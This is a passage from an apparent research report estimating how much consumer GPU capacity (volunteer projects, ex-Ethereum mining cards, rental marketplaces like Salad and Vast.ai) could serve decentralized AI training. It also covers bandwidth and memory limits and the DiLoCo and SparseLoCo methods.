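The work was also much easier to share out than training a model. A Folding@home computer contacts the project's servers only at the start and end of a job, which takes from tens of minutes to a few days. Each SETI@home job covered 107 seconds of radio data, in a file of less than a megabyte, and took a typical CPU more than two hours or an Nvidia card about nine minutes. If a machine dropped out, the project gave its job to another. Nodes in a training run, by contrast, have to keep exchanging updates to the same model, and a full copy of a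 10-billion-parameter model is 20 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter.

Kryś and colleagues warn against converting Folding@home's speed directly into training speed, because the two kinds of computing are so different. The number of cards is a better guide, though it too will overstate the pool if many cards have too little memory or too slow a connection. For unpaid volunteers, the surge's rate of one card in 700 is therefore closer to an upper bound than to a forecast. The rate before the surge is a more realistic starting point, and the current rate is even lower.

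SETI@home found a way to catch errors and cheating that takes less computing than running every job twice. Once a computer had returned several correct results in a row, the project checked only occasional, randomly chosen jobs from it, which cut the overhead of checking to a few percent. This method relies on two machines giving nearly the same answer to the same job, so a training project could use it only where it can repeat a node's work closely enough to compare.

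The main argument that a training pool could outgrow Folding@home is that people might have stronger reasons to join. Kryś and colleagues think uptake could explode within a few years, much as blockchain networks grew a decade ago. The fear of concentrated AI power that drives the builders of such pools could spread to ordinary computer owners and last longer than the first shock of a pandemic, but it has not yet produced a volunteer movement comparable in size to Folding@home. BOINC Synergy's *Active BOINC Projects* lists a volunteer AI-training project, Axiom Distributed AI, that launched in January 2026, but seven months later BOINC had only about 25,000 active volunteers across all its projects.

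Paying people has worked better. Gridcoin is a cryptocurrency that rewards people for BOINC work in proportion to the computing power they provide. *Powershare Mechanics* reports that its 3,019 active users supplied more than a quarter of BOINC's computing power in December 2018. They made up less than 2% of BOINC's volunteers, and on average each contributed nearly 20 times as much as an unpaid volunteer. The paper is somewhat unreliable, since it lists a single BOINC project as about 30 times faster than the whole platform, probably because of a mistake with units, but its Gridcoin figures are consistent with one another.

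Payment may not have created all this computing power, because people who already had many graphics cards had the most to gain from signing up. Gridcoin also attracted very few people. Small rewards seem to appeal mainly to people with a lot of hardware, so a paid pool would probably contain fewer ordinary gaming PCs and more machines bought to earn money.

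## Where did Ethereum's mining GPUs go after 2022?

In September 2022, people were running about 17 million graphics cards to earn the cryptocurrency Ethereum, roughly 60 times as many as volunteers lent to Folding@home at its peak. No other payment scheme on record has drawn in as many GPUs. When the payments stopped, most of the cards stopped mining within days, and few were later used for AI.

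### How the cards earned money

Ethereum is a network of computers that keeps a shared record of payments. Until 2022 it relied on proof of work, in which computers called miners compete to guess a number, and the winner adds the next batch of payments to the record and collects a reward. The network adjusted the difficulty so that somebody won about every 13 seconds (McDonald, 2021, *Ethereum Emissions*). A miner's share of the rewards therefore depended on its hash rate, the number of guesses it made per second. For each guess, a graphics card had to look up 64 pieces of a dataset of about 4 gigabytes (Xing, 2025, *Exploration of Cryptocurrency Mining-Specific GPUs in AI Applications*). Fast memory therefore mattered more than fast arithmetic, and gaming cards have fast memory.

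On 15 September 2022, Ethereum switched to proof of stake. Under this system, participants pledge some of their own coins instead of doing computation (Fortune, 2022). Miners had been earning more than $20 million a day before the switch, according to *State of the Network* (Merritt, Waters and colleagues, 2022), but Ethereum paid them nothing after it.

### How many cards there were

Nobody counted the cards, but dividing the network's hash rate by that of a typical card gives an estimate. Etherscan's *Ethereum Network Hash Rate Chart* shows a peak of 1,127 trillion guesses per second on 13 May 2022. *The PoW Landscape in the Aftermath of The Merge* (Kiffer, Skorik and colleagues, 2023) gives a rate of 874 trillion a week before the switch.

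For the typical card, McDonald's collection of miners' benchmarks gives a median power draw of 109 watts and, by 2022, about 0.48 million guesses per second per watt. That makes 52 million guesses per second, so just before the switch there were

**874 trillion ÷ 52 million ≈ 17 million cards**

The result depends heavily on which card is typical:

| Typical card | Guesses per second | Cards at the peak | Cards just before the switch |
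|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 3070 (2020) | 60 million | 19 million | 15 million |
| McDonald's median | 52 million | 22 million | 17 million |
| RX 590 (2018) | 27 million | 41 million | 32 million |

The first row matches a tally quoted by DSHR's Blog (2022), in which 1.59% of the old hash rate equalled 232,000 RTX 3070s. The last row uses the card that *Green NFTs* (2022) chose as representative, which was rather old by the time of the switch. McDonald's efficiency figure may be somewhat too high, because his samples of real miners' hardware in late 2021 gave 0.34 to 0.38. Lower efficiency would mean more cards, but some of the hash rate came from ASICs, chips that can only mine, which would mean fewer. Any estimate from 15 to 25 million cards seems defensible.

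McDonald estimated that Ethereum mining's power use peaked at 3.3 gigawatts. At about 145 watts per card, including cooling and other losses, that is 23 million cards. This is mostly a check on the arithmetic, because he started from the same hash rate.

Sales figures are a more independent check. Tom's Hardware's *Ethereum Miners Spent $15 Billion on GPUs Alone During Latest Cryptocraze* divides miners' estimated spending by the average price of a card and gets about 14.2 million cards between late 2020 and early 2022. Miners also had older cards, so this fits well with a fleet of 17 million or more. Tom's Hardware's *700,000 GPUs Shipped to Cryptominers in the First Quarter of 2021* (2021) gives a much lower figure. It reports that 25% of the cards shipped that quarter, or about 700,000, went to miners and speculators. But manufacturers shipped about 49 million cards that year, so 25% of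 one quarter's shipments would be about 3 million. The share and the count can't both be right unless they refer to only part of the market.

The fleet's training speed depends on which cards it contained. In November 2021, 55% of cards on the mining software HiveOS were Nvidia and 45% were AMD, according to statistics McDonald cites. By their makers' specifications, the RTX 3070, a common Nvidia model, reaches about 41 trillion FLOP/s at 16 bits, and the RX 580, a common AMD model, reaches about 6 trillion. A 55/45 mix of the two averages about 25 trillion, so seventeen million such cards have a peak speed of about 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s, equal to that of about 430,000 H100s.

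In a hundred days at 30% utilisation, Ethereum's mining GPUs could in theory do about 10²⁷ FLOP, around 400 times what Google used to train PaLM. But most of the machines they were installed in were unsuited to training.

### Where the cards went

Just before the switch, the average card earned about $1.20 a day. It drew about 2.9 kilowatt-hours a day from the wall, which cost 29 cents at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. Other coins that GPUs could mine paid just over $1 million a day in total, according to The Block. If the whole fleet had moved to them, each card would have earned about 6 cents a day.

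Many miners tried other coins anyway. Kiffer and colleagues measured the increase in hash rate on the 20 coins that gained most. Each coin uses a different puzzle, so they used the speeds of 12 popular cards to convert these increases into the equivalent Ethereum hash rate. At the peak, on the day of the switch, at least 41% of Ethereum's old hash rate had moved to other coins. The table gives the rates for the main destinations in trillions of guesses per second. These rates are unconverted, so the rows can't be added up. The last column comes from Haig's *More Than 80% of Ethereum Miners Pull the Plug After Merge*.

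| Coin | 7 September | 15 September | Late September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethereum Classic | 50 | 308 | 161 |
| Ergo | 26 | 149 | 26 |
| EthereumPoW | did not exist | 46 | 45 |
| Ravencoin | 4 | 19 | 17 |

Ergo and EthereumPoW briefly went higher than this, to 234 and 79 by Haig's figures. Ergo then lost its entire gain in under two weeks. When many miners switched to a coin, its mining difficulty rose, everyone's earnings fell, and many left again.

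One month after the switch, 23% of Ethereum's old hash rate was still mining other coins, according to DSHR's Blog. No coin was profitable to mine with electricity at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. Kiffer and colleagues found that at least 12% of the old hash rate was still mining in March 2023, when the same amount of computation earned about an eighth of what it had earned on Ethereum. The average card earned 15 cents a day, which covers its electricity only if power costs about 5 cents per kilowatt-hour or less.

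A week before the switch, Harper and Vera (2022) calculated in *How Much ETH Hashrate Can Ethereum Classic and Other Coins Absorb?* that the alternatives could take 16% of the hash rate before an average miner paying 6 cents per kilowatt-hour stopped making money. This simple comparison of mining income with electricity costs predicted the outcome almost exactly, though the precision was partly luck because coin prices changed in the meantime.

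The share of GPUs that kept mining was probably even lower than 12%, because GPUs were competing with ASICs, machines built specifically for mining. In CoinDesk's *Ex-Ethereum Miners Token Hop to Stay Alive After the Merge* (2022), an executive at NiceHash, a marketplace for mining power, said that ASICs increasingly dominated Ethereum Classic, the largest destination for former Ethereum miners.

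That leaves roughly 15 million cards that stopped mining, many of which went to gamers. PC Gamer's *Reasons to be cheerful* reports that miners were already dumping cards second-hand before the switch and that many cards halved in price during 2022. According to Harper and Vera, the average eBay price of an RTX 3090, the fastest gaming card of 2020, had fallen by 68% in a year. In China, prices dropped by as much as 40% after the switch, according to CryptoSlate's *Miners flee PoW tokens as token prices tank, GPU value flounders*.

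No good count exists of how many cards people resold, stored or threw away. The cards that gamers bought are already part of the consumer stock estimated earlier, since a card from 2021 may well still be in use in 2026. Adding the old mining fleet to that estimate would count them twice.

### The firms that turned to AI

A few mining companies did become AI companies, most famously CoreWeave, which now rents computing to AI developers. CoreWeave earned $9.7 million from Ethereum mining in 2022, or 61% of its revenue that year, according to The Block's *CoreWeave previously mined Ethereum* (2025). At $1.20 per card per day, earning that much before mining ended in mid-September would have taken about 30,000 cards. By the end of 2024 the company had more than 250,000 GPUs, according to Renaissance Capital's *AI-focused cloud computing provider CoreWeave files for an estimated $3.5 billion IPO*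 (2025). The Energy Mag's *CoreWeave Reports $1.9B AI Revenue in IPO with 62% Margin* (2025) reports that it spent $8.7 billion on property, equipment and software that year. So its old mining cards can account for only a small part of its AI business. CoreWeave was also already renting out chips for AI before Ethereum mining ended.

HIVE, a Canadian miner, is a better test of whether old cards could be reused, because it tried to reuse its own. Blockworks' *Miners Hive Blockchain Technologies, Hut 8 Prep for Ethereum Merge* lists about 38,000 Nvidia cards in HIVE's fleet, including A4000, A5000, A6000 and A40 models. These are workstation and data-centre cards with 16 to 48 GB of memory, which made the fleet unusually suitable for reuse. HIVE Digital Technologies' *HIVE’s Evolution Continues with GPU Cloud Venture* describes a plan to turn the whole fleet into a cloud service.

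HIVE was slow to move its GPUs to AI work. Its chief told Fintech.ca (2023) that the company could move more of them as it acquired more servers to put them in. In late 2023, over a year after the switch, only 2,600 of its GPUs were doing this sort of work, with 4,800 planned, according to Bitcoin News (2023). That is at most 7% of the original fleet, since HIVE had also been buying new GPUs and some of the 2,600 may have been new.

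Hut 8, another Canadian miner, already had a computing business beside its mining. That business's revenue barely changed in the year after the switch. Hut 8 reported $4.4 million for the third quarter of 2022 and $4.5 million for the third quarter of 2023. Hut 8's *Compute* lists its GPUs for June 2025 as 1,000 H100s, a chip that Ethereum miners never used. In Bloomberg's *AI Needs Specialized Processors. Crypto Miners Say They Have Them* (2023), Hut 8's chief executive spoke of converting the mining infrastructure to "new cards and workloads". Buildings, power contracts and experience with running hot machines were most of what carried over.

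Bloomberg also quotes an estimate from Bitpro, a broker for miners, that 5 to 15% of mining GPUs could be reused for AI and similar work. For a fleet of 17 million, that is between 0.9 and 2.6 million cards. The range is a broker's judgement rather than a measurement, and it includes lighter jobs such as generating images. HIVE's experience suggests that even suitable cards are slow to move to this kind of work.

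### Why mining rigs were bad at training

Mining needs very little besides the graphics card's own memory, so miners saved money on the other parts. A rig usually held about six cards on one cheap motherboard. McDonald notes that the parts other than the cards might draw as little as 20 watts, while a hobbyist's ordinary PC draws 50 to 100 watts when idle. Training software needs a decent processor and enough main memory to prepare data and supply it to six cards without delays.

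The links between the cards were a bigger problem. Miners often connected each card to the motherboard through a single PCIe 3.0 lane, which carries about 1 gigabyte per second, compared with nearly 16 for a full slot. An update to a model of 2 billion parameters takes 4 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, so each card would need at least four seconds to send it. Low-communication training would ease this, but only if the whole model fitted on each card.

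Most of the mining cards had too little memory to hold a large model. The RTX 3070 and the common version of the RX 580 both have 8 GB. That was plenty for Ethereum's 4 GB dataset, but it holds only 4 billion parameters at 16 bits, with no space left for the other data that training has to store.

A rig could also mine over a very poor internet connection, because it only received a short description of the next puzzle and sent back the number it found. Miners therefore chose places with cheap electricity, such as the hydropower regions of southern China, and had little reason to pay for fast uploads.

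Some mining cards were bad at training by design. Nvidia sold its CMP series purely for mining, without display outputs, so owners couldn't resell the cards to gamers. Xing tested the best of them, the CMP 170HX, which uses the same chip design as the A100, a data-centre card widely used for AI training. It had 8 GB of memory and a link of about 1 gigabyte per second. Nvidia had cut its 32-bit speed to about 0.4 trillion FLOP/s, a thirty-second of what the chip should reach. Xing raised this to 6.2 trillion by switching off one type of instruction. In 16-bit arithmetic, the card came close to its rated 50 trillion on simple benchmarks but reached only 6.3 trillion in PyTorch, the software most people use for training.

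These restricted cards were only a small part of the fleet. Xing estimates from Nvidia's revenue for one financial year that 460,000 to 640,000 were sold, and considers that an undercount. That is about 3 or 4% of the fleet's 17 million cards. Most miners owned ordinary gaming cards, and once such a card is back in a gaming PC with a full slot and a home internet connection, its only remaining drawback is its small memory.

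### What the payments bought

If about 200 million graphics cards were in use at the time, as assumed for Folding@home, about one in 12 was mining Ethereum, compared with one in 700 running Folding@home at its peak. This difference alone doesn't establish that payment could bring a twelfth of all gaming cards into a training pool.

Most of the cards that mined Ethereum were never idle gaming cards. McDonald analysed about 70,000 active machines in Nanopool, a group of miners who shared their rewards. Machines with a hash rate low enough to be a single card made up 31% of the total but did 3% of the work, while machines the size of a full rig did 74%. If Nanopool was typical, single-card machines contributed about half a million cards, or one in 400 of all cards in use. That is less than twice Folding@home's peak, even though the miners were making a profit. Mining profits mostly led people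 to buy new cards, and people buying machines to earn money from training would choose different ones from those miners built.

The fleet also grew and shrank with Ethereum's price. The hash rate rose from 465 to 747 trillion hashes per second between July and November 2021, during a price rally, according to The Block's *Ethereum hash rate sets all-time high as price surges* (2021). After a market crash, it fell by 22% between the May 2022 peak and the week before the switch.

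Most cards stopped mining when their earnings no longer covered electricity, but a few miners carried on at a loss. Kiffer and colleagues found people in discussion forums who were betting on higher coin prices, heating their homes with their cards or mining out of conviction. Covering electricity is enough only for people who already own a card. Someone deciding whether to buy one also has to earn back its price, so a pool that merely covers electricity would probably keep existing cards for a while but not attract many new ones.

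Ethereum could pay miners $20 million a day although nobody was buying the computation, because the money came from transaction fees and from newly created coins that investors were willing to buy. A training pool would need paying customers, donors or a coin that people want to hold. At Ethereum's final rate of $1.20 per card per day, a pool the size of Folding@home's at its peak would cost about $34 million for a hundred days.

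## How much idle GPU time can be rented from private owners?

The two marketplaces with the most usable figures, Vast.ai and Salad, together offer about 36,000 to 80,000 graphics cards. Even the upper figure is less than a third of what volunteers lent to Folding@home at its peak, and about half a percent of Ethereum's old mining fleet. Supply seems to be limited more by a lack of customers than by a lack of willing owners. The marketplaces can pay an owner only when a customer has a job to run, and few customers want this kind of computing.

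### How a rental works

Salad, a company based in Utah, rents out gamers' PCs. The owner installs an app on a Windows computer, and the app runs jobs when the computer is idle. Salad tests the graphics card's speed before admitting it and keeps scoring its reliability afterwards.

A buyer packs a program and everything it needs into a container, which runs the same way on any machine, then picks a type of graphics card and the number of copies to run. Each PC downloads the container and runs it inside a virtual machine, which separates it from the rest of the computer. According to Salad, billing starts when the container starts running, so a slow download costs the buyer nothing. If the owner comes back to play a game, Salad starts a replacement on another PC. The replacement has an empty disk, so buyers have to save their progress elsewhere. Owners collect a balance they can withdraw through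 PayPal or spend on games and gift cards.

Vast.ai asks more of its owners, whom it calls hosts. *How Much Money Can You Earn Renting Out Your GPU on Vast.ai?* (Team Vast, 2026) explains that a host has to install Ubuntu Linux and set up drivers and network ports, which takes an hour or more. The machine must also pass a self-test that simulates real work before Vast.ai will consider verifying it (*Minimal Requirements for Verification*). Verified machines rank higher in search results.

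Hosts set their own prices and can offer three kinds of rental:

- **On demand:** the buyer pays a fixed price, and the host must keep the machine available until the contract's end date.
- **Interruptible:** buyers bid against each other, and the highest bidder's job runs while the others wait.
- **Reserved:** the buyer commits to weeks or months in exchange for a discount.

The on-demand terms don't suit someone who wants the card back every evening, so most of Vast.ai's supply seems to come from people who run machines as a business. According to *Vast.ai Named Among Fastest Growing Vendors by Ramp and Brex* (Team Vast, 2026), the company had nearly 20,000 GPUs in 5,000 machines from just over 1,000 hosts in March 2026, or about 20 GPUs per host. The hosts range from hobbyists to data centres, and some of the GPUs are H100s, so fewer than 20,000 are consumer cards.

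Render, io.net and Akash run similar marketplaces built around their own cryptocurrencies. Render started out serving artists who needed computing power to draw 3D scenes.

### How many machines are online

All these counts come from the companies themselves, and Salad's have been especially erratic. The Defiant's *Sogni and Salad Expand DePIN for GenAI Art* (2025), a press release, mentions more than 60,000 GPUs. A year later, Salad's founder, Miles, reported 60,000 daily active machines in *RNP-023 Approved*. By November 2026, Salad's website listed just over 16,000, and an older, undated Salad page lists 11,000.

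Salad may have lost most of its machines within a few months, or it may have changed how it counts them. Its expected revenue gives a rough check on the number. Noda (2026) reports in *RenderCon 2026* that Salad expected about $4.3 million in its first year as part of Render's network. At an average of 10 cents an hour, that would pay for about 4,900 cards running day and night. The projection may leave out part of Salad's business, because its payments are moving to Render's system in stages, but it is still hard to reconcile with 60,000 busy machines.

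A daily count also includes PCs that were online for only an hour or two. Salad's *Network Monitor* explains that the company doesn't show owners a total because it may take several machines to cover one 24-hour job.

Like the volunteer projects, Salad has far more past contributors than active ones. More than 450,000 GPUs have contributed since 2018, so the 16,000 active ones are under 4% of the total. When Salad's members mostly mined cryptocurrency, TechPowerUp reported nearly 10,000 daily users out of more than 250,000 sign-ups, which is about the same share.

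| Network | Latest usable count | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Vast.ai | nearly 20,000 GPUs | All GPUs on the marketplace, including data-centre chips |
| Salad | 16,000 to 60,000 GPUs | Machines active at some point in a day |
| Render | 1,140 nodes | Nodes that handle jobs in a quarter |

The Render figure comes from BlockEden.xyz (2026), which also gives a total of 5,600 nodes. Crypto News Navigator says the 5,600 counts every node that has ever joined, which would explain why so few of them work. Salad's machines are now also part of Render's network, so adding the two networks' later totals would count Salad's machines twice.

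For Akash and io.net, spending is more informative than machine counts. Javed's *Q1 2026 Report* says Akash's customers had spent $5 million on computing since Akash began. Noda puts io.net's revenue at about $20 million.

If each of Salad's active machines has one consumer GPU, between one in 3,600 and one in 13,500 of the world's gaming cards and laptops is on Salad. That is a larger share than Folding@home has now (one in 34,000), but much smaller than Folding@home had in spring 2020 (one in 700).

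### The fake GPUs on io.net

In April 2024, io.net was preparing to give tokens to people who had connected GPUs to its network. Its chief executive said about 1.8 million fake GPUs had tried to connect, according to The Block's *Solana-based DePIN io.net CEO claims network was attacked in detailed postmortem*. Protos' *Solana project CEO says ‘sybil attackers’ gamed metric hoping for airdrop* reports that some people sold virtual GPUs for this purpose, and others used leaked user IDs to make non-existent machines appear on io.net's public display.

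The display had shown more than half a million nodes. The company tested them and called 120,000 verified, but Protos reports that this number was doubtful too. After a security update, active connections fell from 600,000 to 10,000, according to ABMedia's *io.net回應攻擊事件*. The 10,000 was too low, because the update also cut off genuine owners who hadn't restarted their software. The true number could have been anywhere in between, and a range that wide is useless for estimating computing power.

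io.net eventually caught fake machines by sending heavy jobs to suspicious ones and banning those that couldn't finish them, according to IO Content Hub's *Token and Reward Related News*. Fakes are a much smaller problem where owners earn money only from real jobs, as they do on Vast.ai. A training pool that rewarded people just for being connected would invite the same fraud, and its membership figures would be just as unreliable.

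### Prices

The price trackers PriceGPU and MiningBoard, in *Rent RTX 5090*, and its wider price list, give the following hourly prices for buyers in 2026:

| Card | Marketplace | Price per hour | Month |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 3090 | Salad | $0.13 | April |
| RTX 4080 | Salad | $0.17 | April |
| RTX 4090 | Salad | $0.24 | April |
| RTX 4090 | io.net | $0.30 | August |
| RTX 5090 | Clore.ai | $0.20 | April |
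| RTX 5090 | Vast.ai | $0.27 | April |
| RTX 5090 | io.net | $0.85 | April |

Renting an RTX 5090 cost four times as much on io.net as on Clore.ai in the same month, so there is no single market price. Prices also change quickly. MiningBoard found in May that rental income from an RTX 4090 had risen by 63% in 90 days.

Vast.ai hosts typically keep about 80% of what buyers pay. Team Vast puts a host's earnings from an RTX 5090 at $0.30 to $0.60 an hour, which is more than buyers were paying for the cheapest ones in April. The rise in prices may explain part of the difference, but the company also has a reason to quote high earnings because it is recruiting hosts.

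### How often machines drop out

Salad's *Service Performance and Reliability Overview* gives the most detailed figures on reliability. In 2025 the company ran 100 copies of a program on consumer cards for a week, replacing every machine that dropped out. The copies were interrupted 182 times, and only 25 ran for the full week on the same machine. The runs that ended early lasted 35 hours on average.

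Interruptions fell from more than 45 a day to fewer than 15 as the week went on, probably because the least reliable machines left first. Another possible reason, according to Salad, is that owners have less incentive to interrupt long, well-paid jobs. On average, more than 99% of the requested copies were running.

This is a favourable test because Salad ran it at the highest of its four priority levels, where Salad says no other customer's job can displace the buyer's. Cheaper, lower-priority jobs would stop more often.

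The results are excellent for a business that needs any 100 cards, but less reassuring for a large training run. At the test's average rate, a pool of 100,000 cards would lose about 18 machines every minute, and each replacement would need an up-to-date copy of the model.

Salad states in its system overview that owners leave their gaming PCs unused for an average of 22 hours a day. But unused PCs are often switched off, and Salad asks owners to disable sleep mode and leave the computer on overnight. The 13 hours a day measured for SETI@home is a safer estimate for people who don't follow that advice.

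### What an owner earns

An owner who already has a card comes out ahead if the payout exceeds the cost of electricity:

**electricity cost per hour = kilowatts × price per kilowatt-hour**

**break-even electricity price = hourly payout ÷ kilowatts**

*GPU Mining is Dead. GPU Hosting is the Future*, a blog post by Clore.ai, gives an RTX 4090's power draw as 300 watts. The rest of the PC adds perhaps 80 watts, for a total of 380. MiningBoard's figure for electricity use is almost the same.

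Salad charges buyers 24 cents an hour for this card. If owners keep 80%, as on Vast.ai, they receive about 19 cents. Running the card uses 0.38 kilowatt-hours of electricity an hour, so owners break even when electricity costs about 50 cents per kilowatt-hour. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, they spend 3.8 cents an hour on electricity and make about 15 cents.

The table repeats the calculation, in US cents, for other cards and for a household with expensive electricity. The South Australian government's *Calculate appliance running costs* assumes 42 Australian cents per kilowatt-hour, roughly 28 US cents.

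| Card | Payout per hour | Power, with PC | Profit per hour at 10¢ | Profit per hour at 28¢ | Break-even price per kWh |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5090, low end at Vast.ai | 30¢ | 655 W | 23¢ | 12¢ | 46¢ |
| RTX 4090 at Salad | 19¢ | 380 W | 15¢ | 8¢ | 50¢ |
| RTX 3090 at Salad | 10¢ | 380 W | 6¢ | −1¢ | 26¢ |
| RTX 3060 at Salad's lowest price | 1.2¢ | 200 W | −1¢ | −4¢ | 6¢ |

The last row is a pessimistic case that applies Salad's starting price of 1.5 cents to the weakest Nvidia card Salad names. Most gaming cards are closer to an RTX 3060 than to an RTX 4090, so many owners would make a small profit or lose money.

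These calculations also assume that the card always has work. If jobs fill only half of an RTX 4090's hours and the PC draws 80 watts while waiting, the break-even price falls from 50 to about 41 cents. Waiting is common enough that Salad warns owners about it. A "low" demand rating for a card means that more owners are waiting than there are jobs. Salad's *How Estimated Earnings Work* explains that the app's forecast assumes the current job will continue for 24 hours, so the forecast can be far too high.

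Buying a card to rent it out is riskier. An RTX 5090 costs $3,000, according to TechRadar's *You can now rent a $3000 Nvidia RTX 5090 GPU*. If electricity cost 10 cents per kilowatt-hour and the card were rented around the clock, an owner would need about eight months to earn that back at Vast.ai's highest typical payout and 18 months at its lowest.

### What 100,000 cards would cost

Renting 100,000 RTX 4090s for 100 days is 240 million GPU-hours. At Salad's price of 24 cents an hour, that would cost about $58 million, of which the owners would receive about $46 million. Their electricity would cost $9 million at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour or $26 million at 28 cents, so they would need at least that much to break even.

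A buyer probably couldn't get the cards at that price. The order is for more cards than Vast.ai and Salad have combined, and it would take about one in 60 of the world's consumer cards with 24 GB of memory or more. It would cost more than ten times what Akash's customers have spent in total. The buyer would have to recruit new owners and most likely pay them more.

A fully booked RTX 4090 earns its owner about $4.60 a day, nearly four times what the average card earned from mining Ethereum just before the network switched to proof of stake. Yet Ethereum had 17 million cards, because miners didn't have to wait for customers. So guaranteed work for 100 days might attract owners who now see little point in renting out their cards.

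### New ventures in 2026

Several companies expect AI to bring in more customers. Tom's Hardware's *Startups want to rent your idle gaming PC for AI tasks*, from September 2026, describes two of them. Far Labs, in Abu Dhabi, splits a model into pieces, runs them on several people's machines and assembles the answer. Evolving Edge, in Austin, distributes jobs with Ray, a program that data centres also use. Both focus on inference (running a finished model to answer requests) and on smaller open models.

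Tom's Hardware describes the pay as close to the minimum wage but calls the profitability unproven. The payouts above support its doubt about profitability more than its comparison with wages. A gaming card earns cents an hour, and the new companies will have to compete with Salad's prices while paying for software, support and advertising.

Far Labs has also been careless with numbers. Its launch text on HackerNoon mentions more than 100 million idle consumer GPUs, but HotHardware's *Get Paid To Run AI* gives the project's target as 3 billion idle GPUs. That figure makes sense only if it includes integrated graphics. Akash has meanwhile begun testing Homenode, a product for owners of consumer GPUs.

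Other companies want to put new machines in people's homes, which would add GPUs there without using the ones already in place. Monitor's *Razpršeni domovi namesto podatkovnih centrov* (2026) reports that US pilot projects offer householders up to $2,000 a month to host the machines. The companies can then use existing power connections instead of building data centres that local residents oppose. At 30 to 60 cents an hour, it would take five to nine constantly rented RTX 5090s to cover the top payment. Monitor also lists unreliable home internet, difficult repairs and data security as problems.

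### Why buyers rarely train large models this way

Most of the work on these networks splits into separate jobs. Civitai, an image-generation site, told Salad that it uses more than 600 of Salad's GPUs to make 10 million images a day. Each image needs one card for a short time, and if that card disappears, another can restart the image. Film frames can be rendered the same way. Civitai also trains more than 15,000 LoRAs a month. A LoRA is a small add-on that adapts an existing model to a particular style, and training one is a form of fine-tuning that a single card can usually do alone.

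Machines training one large model together must exchange data with each other. Salad lists training that needs fast direct links between GPUs as a poor fit for its network, and its customers can't filter machines by internet speed. Outside reviewers doubt the marketplaces even for ordinary work. *Salad Cloud*, by Nanos, Nishball and Patel, rates Salad "Underperforming", partly because it lacks modern data-centre chips. Nanos and colleagues give Vast.ai a Bronze, the lowest rating they still recommend, and complain that buyers can't see who provides the machines.

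Renting home cards doesn't save money either, once the efficiency penalty is included. Six RTX 4090s match an H100's training speed and together cost $1.44 an hour at Salad's price. Hosts on Vast.ai earn at least $2.15 an hour for an H100, so buyers pay about $2.70 or more. But if Epoch AI's extrapolated penalty of 6 for 10,000 nodes is right, the same useful work costs about $8.60 on home cards, roughly three times as much as on the H100. Home cards are cheaper only if the penalty is below about 2.

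Some of the networks are also moving away from home computers. Render Network decided to add H100s and other data-centre chips because consumer cards couldn't run some of the leading image and video models. Training those models would take even more memory than running them, because training stores several extra numbers for every parameter.

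## How do memory, upload speed and the number of machines limit the model?

A pool with plenty of computing power can still fail to train a large model. The machines have to exchange their changes to the model over home internet connections, each machine has to hold its part of the model in memory, and every additional copy of the model makes training less efficient. Recent methods have eased the upload problem so much that memory is now the tightest limit for gaming PCs. If every machine has to hold a whole model, the pool can train at most about 7 to 14 billion parameters, however many machines join.

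### Upload speed

Epoch AI puts a typical home upload speed at 60 megabits per second (Mbps). Under plain data parallelism, the nodes exchange a change for every parameter after every training step. If each change is a 32-bit number, and a node has to send one full set and receive another, ten minutes per exchange is enough for

**60 million bits per second × 600 seconds ÷ (2 × 32 bits) ≈ 560 million parameters**

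which Epoch AI rounds to 600 million. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024, has 671 billion parameters. For a model of that size, one exchange would take

**2 × 671 billion × 32 bits ÷ 60 million bits per second ≈ 716,000 seconds, or about 8 days**

DeepSeek-V3 was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens in about 235,000 steps of about 63 million tokens each. With one 8-day exchange per step, the exchanges alone would take about 5,000 years.

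Even the 600-million limit is too high. In *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining*, Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues (2025) trained a model of 512 million parameters in 2,445 steps. By Epoch AI's method, the exchange at each step would take about nine minutes over home connections, or 15 days in total. A single RTX 4090 could do all the training in about a week, so pooling home computers without further measures is slower than using one of them.

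The most important remedy is to exchange less often. DiLoCo, which Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023, works in rounds:

1. Every node starts with the same copy of the model.
2. Each node trains its copy alone for a set number of steps, on its own share of the text. It uses AdamW, the standard rule for turning errors into parameter changes.
3. Each node works out how far its parameters have moved since the start of the round, and the nodes average these differences.
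4. The nodes apply the average to the shared model. They also add momentum, meaning that they repeat part of the changes from earlier rounds.

Nodes that take 30 local steps per round exchange updates a thirtieth as often as nodes that synchronize after every step. According to Epoch AI, DiLoCo went up to 500 local steps per round with only a small drop in quality.

The drop in quality does grow with the length of the round. Researchers measure quality by the loss, the model's average prediction error on text it has not seen. In *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?*, Horoi, Thérien and colleagues (2026) raised the number of local steps in each round from 30 to 240 for a small model on eight nodes, and the loss rose 2%, from 2.950 to 3.008.

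It is less clear whether larger models tolerate long rounds better. Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, tested rounds of up to 300 steps and found that they do. In *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026), however, rounds of 1,000 steps hardly affected a model of 160 million parameters but noticeably hurt models of 600 million and 1.5 billion. Both findings could be right, since 1,000 steps is far outside the range Charles and colleagues tested.

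Nodes can also send less in each exchange. INTELLECT-1 rounded each change to 8 bits, and a later version of DiLoCo used 4. Nodes can also send only the largest changes. They store the rest and add it to the next round's changes, so small changes that keep going in the same direction add up and eventually get sent.

### How SparseLoCo combines these savings

SparseLoCo, the method of Sarfi and colleagues, uses all of these savings together. Write θ for the shared model at the start of a round, θᵣ for node r's copy after its local steps, and eᵣ for what node r has left over from earlier rounds. Each round then has four calculations:

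- **Δᵣ = θ − θᵣ.** The node works out its total change.
- **sᵣ = Q(Top-k(β·eᵣ + Δᵣ)).** It shrinks the leftover slightly by a factor β and adds the new change. Top-k keeps only the k largest values in each block of parameters, and Q rounds them to a few bits. The node sends the result, sᵣ.
- **new eᵣ = β·eᵣ + Δᵣ − sᵣ.** It keeps everything it did not send, including the rounding errors.
- **new θ = θ − α × (average of all sᵣ).** Every node applies the average message, scaled by a step size α.

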